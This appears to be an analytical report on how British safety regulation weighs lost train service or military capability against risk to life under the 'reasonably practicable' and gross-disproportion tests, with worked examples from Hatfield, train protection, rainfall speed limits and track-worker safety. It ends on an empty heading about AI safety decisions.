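Passengers' lost time is the cost most likely to be left out. ORR's old guidance explicitly excluded unpaid inconvenience. Neither ORR's March 2025 summary of RSSB's approach nor *Assessing the costs and benefits of health and safety interventions in rail* (Godfrey and Hines 2026), a report on the new version by two senior ORR officials a year later, mentions the subject. ORR has not publicly abandoned the exclusion, which follows from its view of what the law requires companies to compare. A company that wanted to count its passengers' lost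 minutes against a safety measure would therefore be taking a legal risk.

### Whose loss counts when the state owns the trains?

The government is bringing train operators into public ownership and plans to put track and trains under one organisation, Great British Railways. Under ORR's rule, what counted as a sacrifice depended on who the duty holder was, so these changes could alter what counts even if train delays stay the same.

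In the weekend closure example, the operator lost £100,000 and Network Rail repaid it. If one organisation ran both the track and the trains, it would lose the £100,000 itself and have nobody to compensate, so the total would be the same. But if the compensation had been only £60,000, Network Rail would have counted £60,000, while the merged organisation would count the full £100,000. Merging track and trains would then raise the counted cost of lost service and make some safety measures easier to refuse.

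The position is less clear for an operator that is publicly owned but still separate from the track. If the Department for Transport keeps the operator's fares and covers its costs, a speed limit may leave the operator's own accounts unchanged. The lost fares should still count, even though the narrowest reading of ORR's rule would exclude them, because taxpayers would have to make up the money. Taxpayers already had a large stake in the railway before the current changes. According to ORR, government funding of £12.5bn made up just under half of the railway's income in 2023–24, excluding major improvement projects. The sensible approach is to count the public sector's loss once and ignore payments between public bodies.

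Public ownership also strengthens the case for counting passengers' time. A private company's sacrifice is naturally the money it loses, but a public railway exists largely to get people to places, much as an air force exists to fly missions. On that view, delays are a loss to the railway even if every passenger still pays the fare. However, a busy line carries so many people that delaying each by a minute or two could outweigh a serious danger to a few track workers.

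ORR hasn't settled any of this. Godfrey and Hines discuss Great British Railways as a chance to buy better-designed trains and reform industry standards, but they don't give a new rule on whose losses count.

### How consistently companies apply the test

Most railway companies seldom do these calculations. ORR spoke to 22 passenger and freight operators and other companies for its 2025 review. It found that most duty holders test whether a safety measure is reasonably practicable before they pay for it, but only about half could give an example of putting figures on the costs and benefits. Usually they followed a regulation or established good practice, and if the expense was small they went ahead.

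Lost service can still affect a decision made without figures, if the people who wrote the industry standard considered how much delay the standard would cause. But it is harder to check later whether they gave the delay too much weight or forgot about it. ORR doesn't routinely scrutinise individual decisions on reasonable practicability, so a poor decision may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

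Most operators set the disproportion factor case by case, though Transport for London and ScotRail typically treated a cost of more than three times the benefit as grossly disproportionate. ORR had encouraged deciding case by case in 2008, when it dropped its own rule-of-thumb multipliers. Passenger Focus wanted a clearer ratio, but ORR replied that fixed numbers were no substitute for professional judgement. In 2025 Arup found no clear view within Network Rail of which factors were appropriate, except for level crossings, and recommended that the company consider common ones.

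The disproportion factor can matter more than the rules on which losses to count. ORR put the value of preventing a fatality (VPF) at £2.467m for 2024, so a speed limit that prevents one death every ten years has a safety benefit of about £0.25m a year. ORR cites an old HSE rule of thumb that sets the factor at 2 for a low risk to the public and up to 10 for a high one. The railway must therefore accept up to about £0.5m a year in lost fares with a factor of 2, and up to about £2.5m with a factor of 10.

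Jack gives a different account of "gross" disproportion, in which it mainly allows for uncertainty. Companies can estimate the risk of slips and trips fairly well because they have plenty of data. Train collisions are rare, and their severity varies enormously. Jack notes that two broadly similar accidents, at Southall and Ladbroke Grove, killed 7 and 31 people. On this account, a company could refuse to slow its trains for a well-understood risk if the lost revenue were only moderately greater than the safety benefit, but for a possible collision the lost revenue would have to be much greater. Uncertainty is a better reason than habit for a company's choice of factor. Jack's account fits less well with *Edwards*, where the court required gross disproportion without limiting it to uncertain risks.

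Reputation also affects these decisions. Companies told ORR that they consider how the public would react to an accident that killed several people, and that they are more likely to adopt a measure against a very high risk, even at significant cost. RISSB notes that a railway that has lost public confidence may come under pressure to adopt extra precautions that harm its performance. A company may therefore run trains more slowly than safety law requires to protect its reputation.

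Arup found similar inconsistency in the five Network Rail case studies. Staff routinely used cost-benefit analysis for level crossings but rarely elsewhere. The weakest case was a programme to protect track workers, which changed how Network Rail planned maintenance and how long the work took. Arup found no explicit assessment of whether those changes were reasonably practicable, and gave the programme 1 out of 5 on that point. Network Rail said that many of the measures were new, so it couldn't measure their costs and benefits until it had tried them.

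By March 2026, about 400 people had registered for RSSB's online course, and Network Rail had introduced internal guidance. Its staff had to show at each stage of approving an investment that they had considered reasonable practicability. They also had to use the new tool when responding to recommendations from the Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which doesn't have to consider cost. Network Rail had used the tool for three recommendations, accepting better control of trackside vegetation and rejecting changes to some existing train protection equipment. Godfrey and Hines do not mention lost train service as a factor in any of the three.

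## What happened when rail safety measures cost speed or capacity?

On 17 October 2000 a high-speed train derailed on a broken rail at Hatfield, just north of London. Four people died and about 70 were injured. Railtrack, the private company that then owned Britain's track, feared that rails elsewhere had the same fault, gauge corner cracking, in which small cracks form near the inner edge of a rail and can grow until the rail breaks. Railtrack slowed trains across the country while engineers tested and replaced rails. The law already required Railtrack to weigh a precaution's sacrifice against the risk, though ORR did not issue its detailed guidance on lost service until eight years later.

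### The speed restrictions after Hatfield

John Prescott, the cabinet minister responsible for transport, told Parliament in January 2001 that Railtrack had imposed nearly 1,000 speed restrictions of 20 mph and had to re-lay 450 miles of rail (Hansard, 2001). The monthly counts are less clear because Railtrack gave ministers one set in March (Hansard, *rail speed restrictions*, 2001) and a broader set in July (Hansard, 2001).

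| End of month | Restrictions linked to Hatfield and bad weather | All temporary restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2000 | 346 | 504 |
| November 2000 | 852 | 626 |
| December 2000 | 456 | 1,100 |
| January 2001 | 422 | 1,045 |
| February 2001 | 307 | 964 |

The November figures can't both be right, because the second column should include the first. Railtrack's records were generally poor. The National Audit Office's *Network Rail* (2004) lists Railtrack's weak knowledge of its own track and structures among the reasons the company failed.

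On 23 November the restrictions covered nearly 700 km, by Railway Gazette's count, or about 4% of a network of more than 16,600 route-km. The delays spread further, because a train that crosses one slow section is late for the rest of its journey and may hold up the trains behind it. By early January the average restriction was just under a kilometre long. Over that distance, a train running at 20 mph instead of 100 loses nearly a minute and a half, plus the time it takes to brake and speed up again. The journey from London to Norwich, which normally took 1 hour 47 minutes, was still taking between 2 hours 10 minutes and 2 hours 15 minutes in March 2001.

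The National Audit Office found that trains lost 7.9 million minutes to delays in the last three months of 2000, compared with 3.4 million in the same months of 2001. Its later report, *Reducing passenger rail delays by better management of incidents*, put the cost of 14 million minutes of delay at £1bn or more in passengers' time. At that rate, the extra 4.5 million minutes in 2000 cost passengers at least £320m. Under the rule ORR later adopted, Railtrack could have counted only the part of that loss it paid for.

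Railtrack expected the recovery programme to cost £580m, including £400m in compensation to train and freight operators under their contracts. Passenger operators put their lost fares at £163m, or 19% of what they would normally have earned. The £400m also covers freight and runs to the end of the programme, but the gap is wide enough that the compensation may have exceeded the operators' losses.

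### How many people died on the roads?

Some passengers who gave up on the trains drove instead, which is more dangerous. In November 2000 *The Economist* reported that safety experts expected the extra traffic to cause five deaths and 75 serious injuries. According to BBC News' *Speed limits 'threaten rail safety'* (2000), the magazine also said that Sir Alastair Morton, chairman of the Strategic Rail Authority, had privately told ministers that passengers would be safer if trains ran normally. Drivers had to consult up to 16 pages of altered speed limits, which made them more likely to miss a red signal. The authority's spokeswoman dismissed the magazine's report as "idle speculation". A day earlier the junior minister Keith Hill had told Parliament that no statistics were available to quantify the added risk (Hansard, 2000).

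The forecast of five deaths later appeared in Cass Sunstein's *Risk and Reason* (2002) as an estimate of how many people had died in the first thirty days. The book says a third of rail travellers had switched to the roads because trains suddenly seemed unsafe. In *Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff notes that Sunstein gives no source for the number. Wolff also rejects the explanation, because he thinks passengers were responding sensibly to a service so disrupted that there might as well have been no timetable.

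This disagreement matters because the road deaths were a consequence of the accident if people stopped taking trains for fear of another crash, but a consequence of the precaution if they left because trains were slow. In the second case, Railtrack should have weighed those deaths against the lives it hoped to save. Wolff is probably right that slow trains drove most of them away, because Hill reported that some lines had lost far more passengers than others, and a general fear of trains would have affected all lines more evenly.

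Hill's figures also allow a rough check on the number. In December 2000 fares were down 13%. He said road travel would have risen by about 1% if everyone who had left the railway had driven (Hansard, 2000). In 2001–02, 3,431 people died on the roads, or about 286 a month, so 1% more travel implies about three extra deaths a month.

That is too high, because people who drive also avoid the dangers of going by train. Evans and Addison (2009), in *INTERACTIONS BETWEEN RAIL AND ROAD SAFETY IN GREAT BRITAIN*, found that walking to and from stations accounts for 65% of a traveller's risk of death on a rail journey, and the railway itself for 21%. Mile for mile, a car is about ten times as dangerous to its occupants as a train. But door to door, and counting deaths among other people as well as travellers, switching an average trip from rail to car only slightly more than doubles the expected deaths.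 Subtracting the deaths that would have happened on the rail journeys reduces the three extra road deaths a month to about 1.6.

If fare revenue was down by 19% for three months, the same method gives about seven extra deaths in total, compared with the four in the Hatfield crash. Seven is close to an upper limit, because some people stayed at home or took a coach, and Hill's department saw no significant rise in traffic. But many commuters had already bought season tickets, so the lost revenue may understate how many people stopped travelling by train.

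### Were the restrictions worth their cost?

On that upper estimate, the restrictions would have had to prevent nearly two more accidents like Hatfield within three months to prevent as many deaths as they caused. There was little reason to expect so many from the past record. According to Railway Gazette, derailments caused by broken rails had killed only two people between the 1967 accident at Hither Green, where 49 died, and Hatfield. But nobody knew during those years how widespread the cracking had become, so the old accident rate was a poor guide to the danger in October 2000.

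Railtrack seems to have relied on judgement. According to Hill's answer in Hansard's *rail passenger injuries*, HSE was still seeking estimates of the risk from the company five weeks after the accident. Early in 2001, another minister told the House of Lords that HSE had assessed Railtrack's measures and thought them appropriate to the risk (Hansard).

Railtrack's decision is better judged site by site than by the total cost, because it could have slowed trains at some sites and not at others. Dividing £400m of compensation among 1,000 restrictions gives about £0.4m each. The official value of preventing a death was then a little over £1m. With a disproportion factor of 10, the highest in HSE's old rule of thumb, Railtrack had to accept that cost wherever a restriction would remove at least about a one-in-100 chance of another accident that killed four people. A badly cracked rail on a fast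 line could easily have been that dangerous, but a rail with a few shallow cracks almost certainly wasn't.

Railtrack couldn't reliably tell the two apart, so it slowed trains over both. The trade magazine Passenger Transport later said the restrictions were too widespread and the limits too low. It blamed political pressure for safety at any cost and a board with almost no railway experience. By mid-January Railtrack had refined its approach, and only 110 of the remaining 421 restrictions were still at 20 mph. Raising a limit from 20 to 40 mph over a kilometre of fast line recovers more than half of the lost time, so sorting the sites earlier would have prevented a lot of delay.

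Engineers also found ways to manage the cracks without slowing trains. Consultants told Railtrack in January 2001 that no railway had reported a way to prevent such cracking while running a commercially viable service, but that grinding and lubricating the rails could help control it. Railtrack already had three more grinding trains on the way. By 25 June, the number of restrictions for gauge corner cracking had fallen to 118, according to Hansard (2001). Replacing the rails took longer. The work lasted more than two years, according to RSSB's *Remembering Hatfield*, and Railtrack collapsed long before it was finished.

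### Why Britain fitted the simpler train protection

Trains that passed red signals had caused worse accidents than Hatfield, at Southall in 1997 and Ladbroke Grove in 1999. Britain responded with the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which uses transmitters on the track near selected signals to trigger the brakes if a train passes a red signal or approaches it too fast. The more thorough Automatic Train Protection (ATP) continuously calculates the highest speed from which the train can still stop in time, and brakes if the driver exceeds it. TPWS is much easier to add to an existing railway, but it may brake a very fast train too late to stop it before the point of danger.

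Wolff gives rough costs for both. The last row compares them with the official value of preventing a death in 2003, which was £1.3m.

| | TPWS | ATP |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | About £585m | At least £3.6bn |
| Cost per life saved | £5m to £20m | Close to £100m |
| Cost as a multiple of the official value | 4 to 15 | 77 |

With a factor of 10, whether TPWS passes depends on how long a period the analyst considers and whether injuries count as fractions of a death. ATP fails by a wide margin. Safety regulations made in 1999 reflected this difference by requiring full protection only where reasonably practicable, and something like TPWS elsewhere.

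Fitting TPWS first also weakened the case for ATP. TPWS already prevents many of the collisions that ATP would have prevented, so ATP adds less benefit, while its cost hardly falls. Comparing ATP with no protection at all would give a much better ratio of benefit to cost, but that comparison stopped being relevant once the railway had committed itself to TPWS.

John Uff and Lord Cullen, who had led the inquiries into the two accidents, reported jointly on train protection in 2001. They accepted that full protection would cost far more per life saved than British appraisal normally allows, but still recommended it for the fastest lines, in the form of the European Train Control System (ETCS). ETCS is part of the modern signalling system that RSSB raised with ORR in 2008.

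The effect of ETCS on line capacity depends on the version. With the basic form of Level 1, a train receives new instructions only when it passes a beacon on the track. If the signal ahead clears just after that, the train has to keep slowing until it reaches the next beacon, so fewer trains fit on the line. Level 2 sends instructions by radio, so a train can speed up as soon as the line is clear. A railway that rushed to install Level 1 might lose capacity it could have kept by waiting for Level 2, but passengers would have weaker protection in the meantime. When Wolff was writing, most people who still argued for ATP based their case on its commercial and performance benefits rather than its safety.

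Expensive safety measures can also push people onto the roads. Evans and Addison modelled a system that cuts rail passengers' risk by 10% and raises fares by 5%, enough to pay for about £2bn of equipment. Over roughly a billion rail journeys a year, the system would prevent about 1.3 deaths. But the higher fares would lead some passengers to drive instead, so deaths would rise by a net 0.2 a year. Cheaper measures lose little of their benefit this way. One that cut all rail risk by 10% for a fare rise of only 0.5% would still save about 95% of the lives it was meant to save.

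These figures are for higher fares, but a line that loses capacity also turns passengers away. Evans and Addison caution that the move to the roads only modestly strengthens the main argument against the expensive system, which is its price of tens of millions of pounds for each death prevented. The junior transport minister Kim Howells made a similar point in 2004, when he put the cost of saving a life at about £10m on the railways and £100,000 on the roads (Hansard, 2004). But a dangerous road junction doesn't relieve a railway company of its own legal duty, and the money saved by refusing a signalling scheme doesn't go to the highways budget.

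TPWS is still the main protection on most lines. After two passenger trains collided at Salisbury Tunnel Junction in 2021, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch asked Network Rail to reconsider its decision not to apply later changes to existing TPWS equipment. The aim was to reduce the risk of trains overrunning red signals where the speed limit changes between the first caution signal and the red one.

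Network Rail applied its new cost-benefit guidance and recalculated the best positions for the equipment. ORR reported in March 2026 that Network Rail had concluded the changes were not reasonably practicable. Network Rail also said they would not reduce the risk from poor adhesion (slippery rails), which the investigators had identified at Salisbury.

Those are separate reasons, and the one about adhesion is weaker than it looks. Better-placed equipment may do little for a train that is already sliding, but it could still stop a train whose driver misses a signal on a dry day, and the recommendation covered overruns in general. Network Rail's refusal therefore depends on its comparison of costs and benefits, for which ORR published no figures.

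### Slowing trains in heavy rain

On 12 August 2020 a passenger train near Carmont in Aberdeenshire hit stones and gravel that heavy rain had washed out of a drainage trench. Three people died. The train was travelling at 73 mph, close to the normal limit, because nobody had told the driver to slow down.

Network Rail then began to slow trains much more often in heavy rain. At first it tended to limit speeds over long stretches of line, because a regional forecast couldn't show which cuttings would get the heaviest rain. It has since made more use of rainfall radar, short-range forecasts and information about individual slopes, so controllers can slow trains only where heavy rain hits vulnerable ground and lift the limit once the storm has passed.

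An example with invented figures shows how much delay this can avoid. Suppose trains normally run at 75 mph on a 100-mile route, and a storm brings a blanket limit of 40 mph. The journey takes 150 minutes instead of 80, a delay of 70 minutes. If only ten miles of the route have slopes or drains likely to fail, limiting speed just on those miles delays each train by seven minutes, plus a little for braking. If those miles carry 90% of the risk, the railway keeps 90% of the safety benefit with about a tenth of the delay.

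The other 63 minutes then have to be justified by the remaining tenth of the risk, and may well be grossly disproportionate to it. A company that assessed the blanket limit only as a whole might miss this, because the whole limit could easily pass the test even though ten miles of it provided most of the benefit.

However, a narrow speed limit depends on good information. If the forecast puts the storm in the wrong valley, or the list of dangerous places leaves one out, trains meet the hazard at full speed. At Carmont the debris came from a drain, which a survey focused on natural slopes could easily miss. A blanket limit protects against such mistakes, so part of the delay it causes comes from not knowing where the danger is. As at Hatfield, better information reduces the delay needed for safety. A limit that was reasonable in 2020 may therefore no longer be reasonable once controllers can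 see the rain on a screen.

### Keeping track workers away from moving trains

For many years maintenance teams did much of their work while trains were running, with a colleague acting as lookout to warn the others to step clear. This kept the line open but depended on the lookout never making a mistake. A worker died at Stoats Nest Junction in November 2018, and on 3 July 2019 a train killed two more at Margam in south Wales. Five days later ORR served Network Rail with two improvement notices, which are formal orders to put right a breach of safety law.

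Network Rail greatly reduced work with unassisted lookouts and did more work with the line closed to trains. According to Arup, closures take longer to arrange, can disrupt services, and limit the hours in which staff can work, so maintenance is less efficient. Network Rail's deadline to comply was extended from two years to three because teams plan track work many months ahead.

Arup attributes the lack of a test of reasonable practicability to a misunderstanding. Network Rail appealed against the notices because it wanted more detail on what would count as compliance, and withdrew the appeals once it had agreed a plan with ORR. It then believed it had to deliver the plan, whereas ORR's view is that the test still applied to the agreed actions. Costs came up when the regions drew up their plans, but they did not affect the decision whether to go ahead.

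Arup reports that the safety benefits alone would not have justified the programme, but also that nobody calculated them, so that is a judgement. Later figures suggest the answer was less obvious. Network Rail attributed £262m of extra cost between 2019 and 2024 to track worker safety, and ORR's 2024 value for each death prevented was £2.467m. If Network Rail had to accept costs of up to 10 times the safety benefit, it would have had to accept the £262m for a programme that prevented about 11 deaths, or an equivalent number of injuries. With a factor of 3, the figure rises to about 35.

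Three workers had died in the eight months up to Margam. At that rate 22 or 23 would have died over five years, enough to justify the programme if the factor is 10 but not if it is 3. The rate probably overstates the normal danger, because the eight months ended in a double fatality. But the benefits will last beyond 2024, so it is unfair to weigh the whole cost of changing over against only five years of safety.

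The £262m seems to include some of the cost of the lost access. Network Rail listed the sum among the pressures that had made it less efficient, and Arup thinks changes to maintenance practices may have contributed. If so, the railway found out what the lost access cost only after giving it up.

Fewer hours for maintenance can also endanger passengers. Railtrack knew that the rail at Hatfield needed replacing before it broke, but according to RSSB the work wasn't due until some months later. A programme that protects track workers by making repairs harder to schedule should count any repairs it delays. Arup doesn't describe anyone estimating these delays.

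Technology has reduced the loss of train service less than Network Rail hoped. It tried drones, devices that make the signalling treat a section of track as occupied, and semi-automatic systems that warn workers of approaching trains. Some of these devices have raised concerns, and Network Rail restricts their use. A review it later commissioned suggested that introducing new technology was the weakest part of the programme. Automated track inspection looks more promising. ORR cites, for example, a revised Network Rail standard that uses it to reduce the need for inspections on foot. An inspection that needs nobody on the track puts no worker at risk and doesn't require closing the line.

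## How can lost function be compared with a risk to life?

A duty holder who wants to compare lost function with a risk to life has to express both in the same units, which in a cost-benefit analysis are pounds. The railway can do this reasonably well because it has an official value for preventing a death and can estimate what a late train costs. The armed forces can use the same value for preventing a death, but nobody publishes a figure for what a cancelled patrol costs.

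### The price of a death and the price of a minute

ORR put the VPF at £2.467m for 2024. Arup notes that RSSB recalculates the rail figure every year. Britain's pipeline operators updated theirs in January 2026, in UKOPA's *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2026).

The Ministry of Defence still suggests about £1m in SMP07. HSE once used the same rough figure for hazardous installations, but its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a withdrawn guide to sites where a major chemical accident could happen, already gave about £1.65m for 2008.

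A team that multiplies £1m by a disproportion factor of 5 must give up as much as £5m for each death prevented, which is only about twice the 2024 VPF. To reach five times the 2024 VPF for each death actually prevented, the team's pessimistic estimate of deaths would have to be about two and a half times too high.

The National Audit Office's estimate of £1bn for 14 million minutes of train delay works out at about £71 a minute, which covers the time of everyone on board. A train with 200 passengers who each valued their time at about £21 an hour, for example, would match that figure. The estimate leaves out the operator's lost fares and is nearly twenty years old, so the figure today would be higher. At HSE's VPF for 2008, preventing one death was worth about 23,000 minutes of train delay.

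Under ORR's old rule, a company can count only its own lost fares and compensation, not the £71. After the Hatfield crash, operators lost about £36 in fares for each extra minute of delay, assuming the figures for lost fares and delay cover the same three months.

Nuclear power stations are a simpler case because they sell what they produce. Under ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the nuclear regulator's guide for its inspectors, an operator may count the profit it loses while a station is shut down, but only for the extra time the safety measure adds. If the measure extends an already planned 30-day shutdown to 34 days, and the station loses £1m of profit a day, the sacrifice is £4m.

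### Why military capability has no market price

An air force doesn't sell its missions, so the value of lost missions can't be measured by lost sales. The price of the equipment is a poor substitute, because a capability may be worth much more or much less than the ministry paid for it. The budget for the Ajax vehicles is now over £8bn, yet Simcock found that they fell well short of what operations would have required. An old patrol aircraft with almost no resale value may be worth a great deal to soldiers under fire.

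The value of a military capability also depends on events. Grounding one helicopter out of ten may make little difference in a quiet month, but grounding the only one near a battle could be a disaster. Some capability exists to deter an attack, and if it works, no attack happens, so nobody can observe the benefit.

ONR treats "defence of the realm" and "keeping the lights on" as national factors that it has neither the authority nor the capability to weigh. A nuclear operator can count its lost profit as a cost, but ONR won't consider how badly the country needs the electricity.

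A duty holder in the armed forces can at least put limits on the value of lost capability. If an ally could fly the same missions for £6m, the loss is at most about £6m, however valuable the missions are. Where there is no substitute, the duty holder can calculate the largest loss that the safety benefit would justify, as in the earlier sums about grounding the Nimrod, and then judge only whether the missions are worth more than that.

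### Scoring the options instead

SMP07 describes an alternative called decision analysis for cases where some factors are hard to express in money. The team weights each factor by its importance and scores every option against every factor. It multiplies each score by the factor's weight, adds up the results for each option and prefers the option with the highest total.

For the helicopters with the faulty display, the choice is between banning night flying and having a second crew member check the instruments. The team scores each option out of 10. A high capability score means the fleet keeps most of its missions, and a high cost score means the option is cheap.

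| | Night-flying ban | Second crew member checks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 9 | 5 |
| Capability | 3 | 8 |
| Cost | 8 | 6 |
| Total if safety is 50%, capability 30%, cost 20% | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Total if safety is 30%, capability 50%, cost 20% | 5.8 | 6.7 |

The ban wins if safety has a larger weight than capability. If the team swaps the two weights, the crew check wins, although nothing about the helicopters has changed. If each weight is 40%, the options tie at 6.4. A team that knows the scores before it sets the weights can choose the winner, so it should set the weights before it scores the options and report how much the weights would have to change to alter the result.

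The totals also can't show whether a sacrifice is grossly disproportionate. In the earlier version of this example, the duty holder had to ban night flying if it was worth £3m a year but not if it was worth £15m. A capability score of 3 could describe either case. The team could fix this by setting a point of capability equal to a fixed number of pounds and a point of safety equal to a fixed number of deaths, but then it would have priced the capability and might as well do a cost-benefit analysis.

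Scoring also raises a legal difficulty because it selects only one option, whereas HSE told its inspectors that a duty holder must adopt every option, or combination of options, that is reasonably practicable. The duty holder can't choose a less protective option just because it is much cheaper. For example, the helicopters might need both the crew checks by day and the ban at night.

ONR accepts weighted criteria, but it expects operators to start from the safest option and choose the safest one that is reasonably practicable. A project team that worked in that order could use the scores to help explain its reasons, but it would still have to justify rejecting the ban.

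### How large a disproportion is gross?

Even if both sides had perfect prices, the duty holder would still need a disproportion factor. HSE's rule of thumb is a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE traces these numbers to the evidence it gave in the 1980s at the public inquiry into Sizewell B, a nuclear power station, but it has never turned them into a formula. For major hazard sites, it assumed that the factor rises from 1 towards 10 as the risk grows, but admitted that how it rises was "still unclear".

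Arup compared the factors that various organisations use. The last column below converts each factor into the largest sacrifice an organisation would have to make to prevent one death. The British rows use the 2024 VPF, and the Australian and Canadian rows use the organisations' own 2020 values.

| Organisation | Factor | Largest sacrifice per death prevented |
|---|---|---|
| HSE, general guidance | 2 to 10 | £4.9m to £24.7m |
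| HSE, major hazard sites | 1 to 10 | £2.5m to £24.7m |
| British nuclear regulator, high risks | 10 | £24.7m |
| British non-mainline and high-speed railways | 3 | £7.4m |
| A British energy operator | 1 to 100 | £2.5m to £247m |
| Australian rail regulator | 2 to 10 | A$10m to A$50m |
| Canadian main-line railway | 3 to 8 | C$25.5m to C$68m |

Ireland's main-line railway adjusts the VPF instead of using a fixed factor. It triples the value for accidents where the railway has the main duty of care, and halves it where the victim was acting illegally. The weight therefore depends on who was responsible, not on how large the risk was. An analyst who applied a British factor of 3 to the tripled Irish value would give each death nine times its basic value.

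In defence, the factor for workers often matters most because crews bear much of the risk. In the earlier helicopter example, a night-flying ban required a sacrifice of £3.1m a year. Using HSE's factor of 3 for workers instead of 5 lowers the limit on that sacrifice from £5m to £3m, so the duty holder may keep flying at night.

ORR dropped its fixed multipliers in 2008, after most of the rail industry and other safety regulators had moved away from using them. It reasoned that every investment decision is different and that the law puts the duty on companies because they are best placed to judge. But the company best placed to judge is also the one that would lose the money. Without a number, two companies could face the same risk and the same loss of service, reach opposite decisions, and both claim to have used professional judgement.

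Lloyd's Register Group wanted ORR to go further and replace "grossly disproportionate" with "proportionate". It thought the wide margin had made up for poor estimates of risk, and that those estimates had since improved. ORR refused because Parliament had chosen the words of the 1974 Act in light of *Edwards*, and only the courts could overrule that judgment.

The gross disproportion test also troubles economists because it appears to conflict with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve this apparent conflict in *ALARP*. The conflict is sharper when a train runs slower for safety, because the passengers who lose time may be the same people the measure protects.

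The factors may change, because HSE (2025) is reviewing its ALARP guidelines for inspectors, most of which date from 2001. But HSE says it still relies on its framework for tolerable risk and hasn't changed it.

### How much revenue could the £5m rail scheme lose?

The safety scheme in ORR's worked example had a discounted cost of £6.67m and a discounted benefit of £9.04m. With a factor of 2, the company must accept a total sacrifice of up to twice the benefit, or £18.08m. Subtracting the scheme's own cost leaves £11.41m. If the scheme also slows the trains, the company may refuse it only when the lost revenue is more than that.

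| Factor | Discounted revenue loss needed to refuse | Equivalent each year for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £2.37m | £0.28m |
| 2 | £11.41m | £1.37m |
| 3 | £20.45m | £2.46m |
| 10 | £83.73m | £10.07m |

Raising the factor from 2 to 10 increases the revenue the company must be willing to lose by more than seven times, because the cost of the scheme stays the same.

If the company could count passengers' time, delays would reach the limit much sooner. At £71 a minute, £1.37m a year is about 53 minutes of train delay a day. On a line with 100 trains a day, delaying each by about half a minute would be enough to justify refusing the scheme. ORR's exclusion of unpaid passenger time may therefore matter more than whether the factor is 2 or 3.

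### When the lost function would have saved lives

Withdrawing equipment that protects people transfers risk, as with the earlier casualty evacuation flights. The answer can reverse depending on whether an analyst subtracts the new deaths from the safety benefit or adds them to the sacrifice.

Let *B* be the harm that the withdrawal prevents, *L* the harm that it causes, and *C* every other part of the sacrifice. *D* is still the disproportion factor. The two methods are:

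Deaths on the risk side: refuse if *C* > *D* × (*B* − *L*)

Deaths on the sacrifice side: refuse if *C* + *L* > *D* × *B*

Suppose a fault in an armoured carrier kills an expected two soldiers a year. If the army withdraws the carriers, its troops will travel in unprotected trucks, and roadside bombs will kill an expected six more soldiers a year. Assume there are no other costs. If we count the six deaths on the risk side, withdrawal causes a net loss of four lives a year, so there is no safety case for it. If we count them on the sacrifice side, with a factor of 5, the army must withdraw the carriers unless more than ten soldiers a year would die as a result, so it would have to lose six soldiers to save two.

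This happens because the factor gives a life on the risk side five times the weight of a life on the sacrifice side. The reason for weighting lives against money doesn't apply when comparing two soldiers in the same army, so transferred deaths should be counted on the risk side, one for one.

HSE put the chemical drums on the risk side too, but only to the extent that the duty holder controls the added risk. The ministry decides which vehicles its soldiers use, so it clearly controls much of the danger they would face in trucks. A railway that slows its trains doesn't control whether a passenger drives instead, so on a strict reading the extra road deaths would count on neither side.

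ONR also excludes risks outside an operator's undertaking from the operator's own ALARP test. But ONR may consider the balance of risk elsewhere, such as at another company's site, when it makes regulatory decisions. A regulator with that discretion could choose not to require a precaution that would kill more people than it saved. ONR expects operators to stop using an ageing facility whose risk is intolerable, "unless there is no safer alternative". An army with only unprotected trucks is in a similar position to an operator with no safer alternative.

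One objection is that an employer is more responsible for deaths from its own faulty equipment than for deaths that an enemy causes. This might justify giving deaths from the fault somewhat more weight. But a factor of 5 would mean accepting almost five deaths from bombs to prevent one from the fault, and soldiers who face both dangers would be unlikely to choose that.

The quality of the evidence is a better reason for caution. Engineers can often measure how frequently a part fails, but the number of soldiers a carrier will save depends on where the army sends it next year. If failures would kill two people and the carriers would save anywhere from one to ten, withdrawing the carriers might save one life overall or lose eight. The analyst should show that range rather than move the deaths to the sacrifice side, which would discount them by the same amount however good the evidence was.

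### Testing the answer

A sensitivity analysis changes one or more assumptions to see whether the conclusion still holds. HSE particularly expects one from a duty holder who uses a cost-benefit analysis to argue that a precaution isn't reasonably practicable. Estimates of how often an accident will happen may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. ORR also asked for results with and without an allowance for optimism bias, the tendency to underestimate what a project will cost.

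Take the earlier case in which the £5m scheme also loses £0.4m a year in fares, for a total discounted cost of about £10.0m. With a factor of 2, the results are:

| Assumption changed | Total cost | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £10.0m | £18.1m | Required |
| Lost fares double to £0.8m a year | £13.3m | £18.1m | Required |
| The scheme itself costs 40% more | £12.7m | £18.1m | Required |
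| VPF is £1m, as in SMP07 | £10.0m | £11.1m | Required |
| Scheme prevents 0.3 deaths a year instead of 0.6 | £10.0m | £9.0m | May refuse |
| Scheme prevents 0.06 deaths a year | £10.0m | £1.8m | May refuse |

The answer changes if the scheme prevents fewer than about 0.33 deaths a year, or one every three years. The company should therefore put more effort into estimating accidents than into working out whether it will lose £0.4m or £0.8m in fares. It also needs to test changes to its assumptions together. With both the £1m VPF and the doubled loss of fares, the cost is £13.3m against a limit of £11.1m, so the company may refuse the scheme, although it could not do so with either change alone.

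HSE told inspectors that, where uncertainty is large, they should expect duty holders to adopt measures that look reasonable at first sight. That works for the rail scheme, where too much caution would at worst waste money and slow trains. It doesn't help with the armoured carriers, because soldiers could die whether the carriers are kept or withdrawn.

HSE agrees with ORR that a CBA can't settle the matter alone, however well the analyst tests it. ONR adds that a CBA can't override a legal duty or justify an intolerable risk or poor engineering. The Ministry of Defence thinks CBA is best for ranking options by value for money. It notes that projects have often spent considerably more than the £1m it suggests, for example because a precaution was already common elsewhere or to protect industrial relations or their reputation.

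These limits are especially useful when lost capability is the largest item, because otherwise one commander's guess at its value could decide the calculation. Under ONR's basic test, the operator must explain what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it shouldn't do it. For the helicopters, that means describing which night missions the fleet would lose, who depends on them and whether anyone else could fly them.

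## How is lost capability treated in AI safety decisions today?

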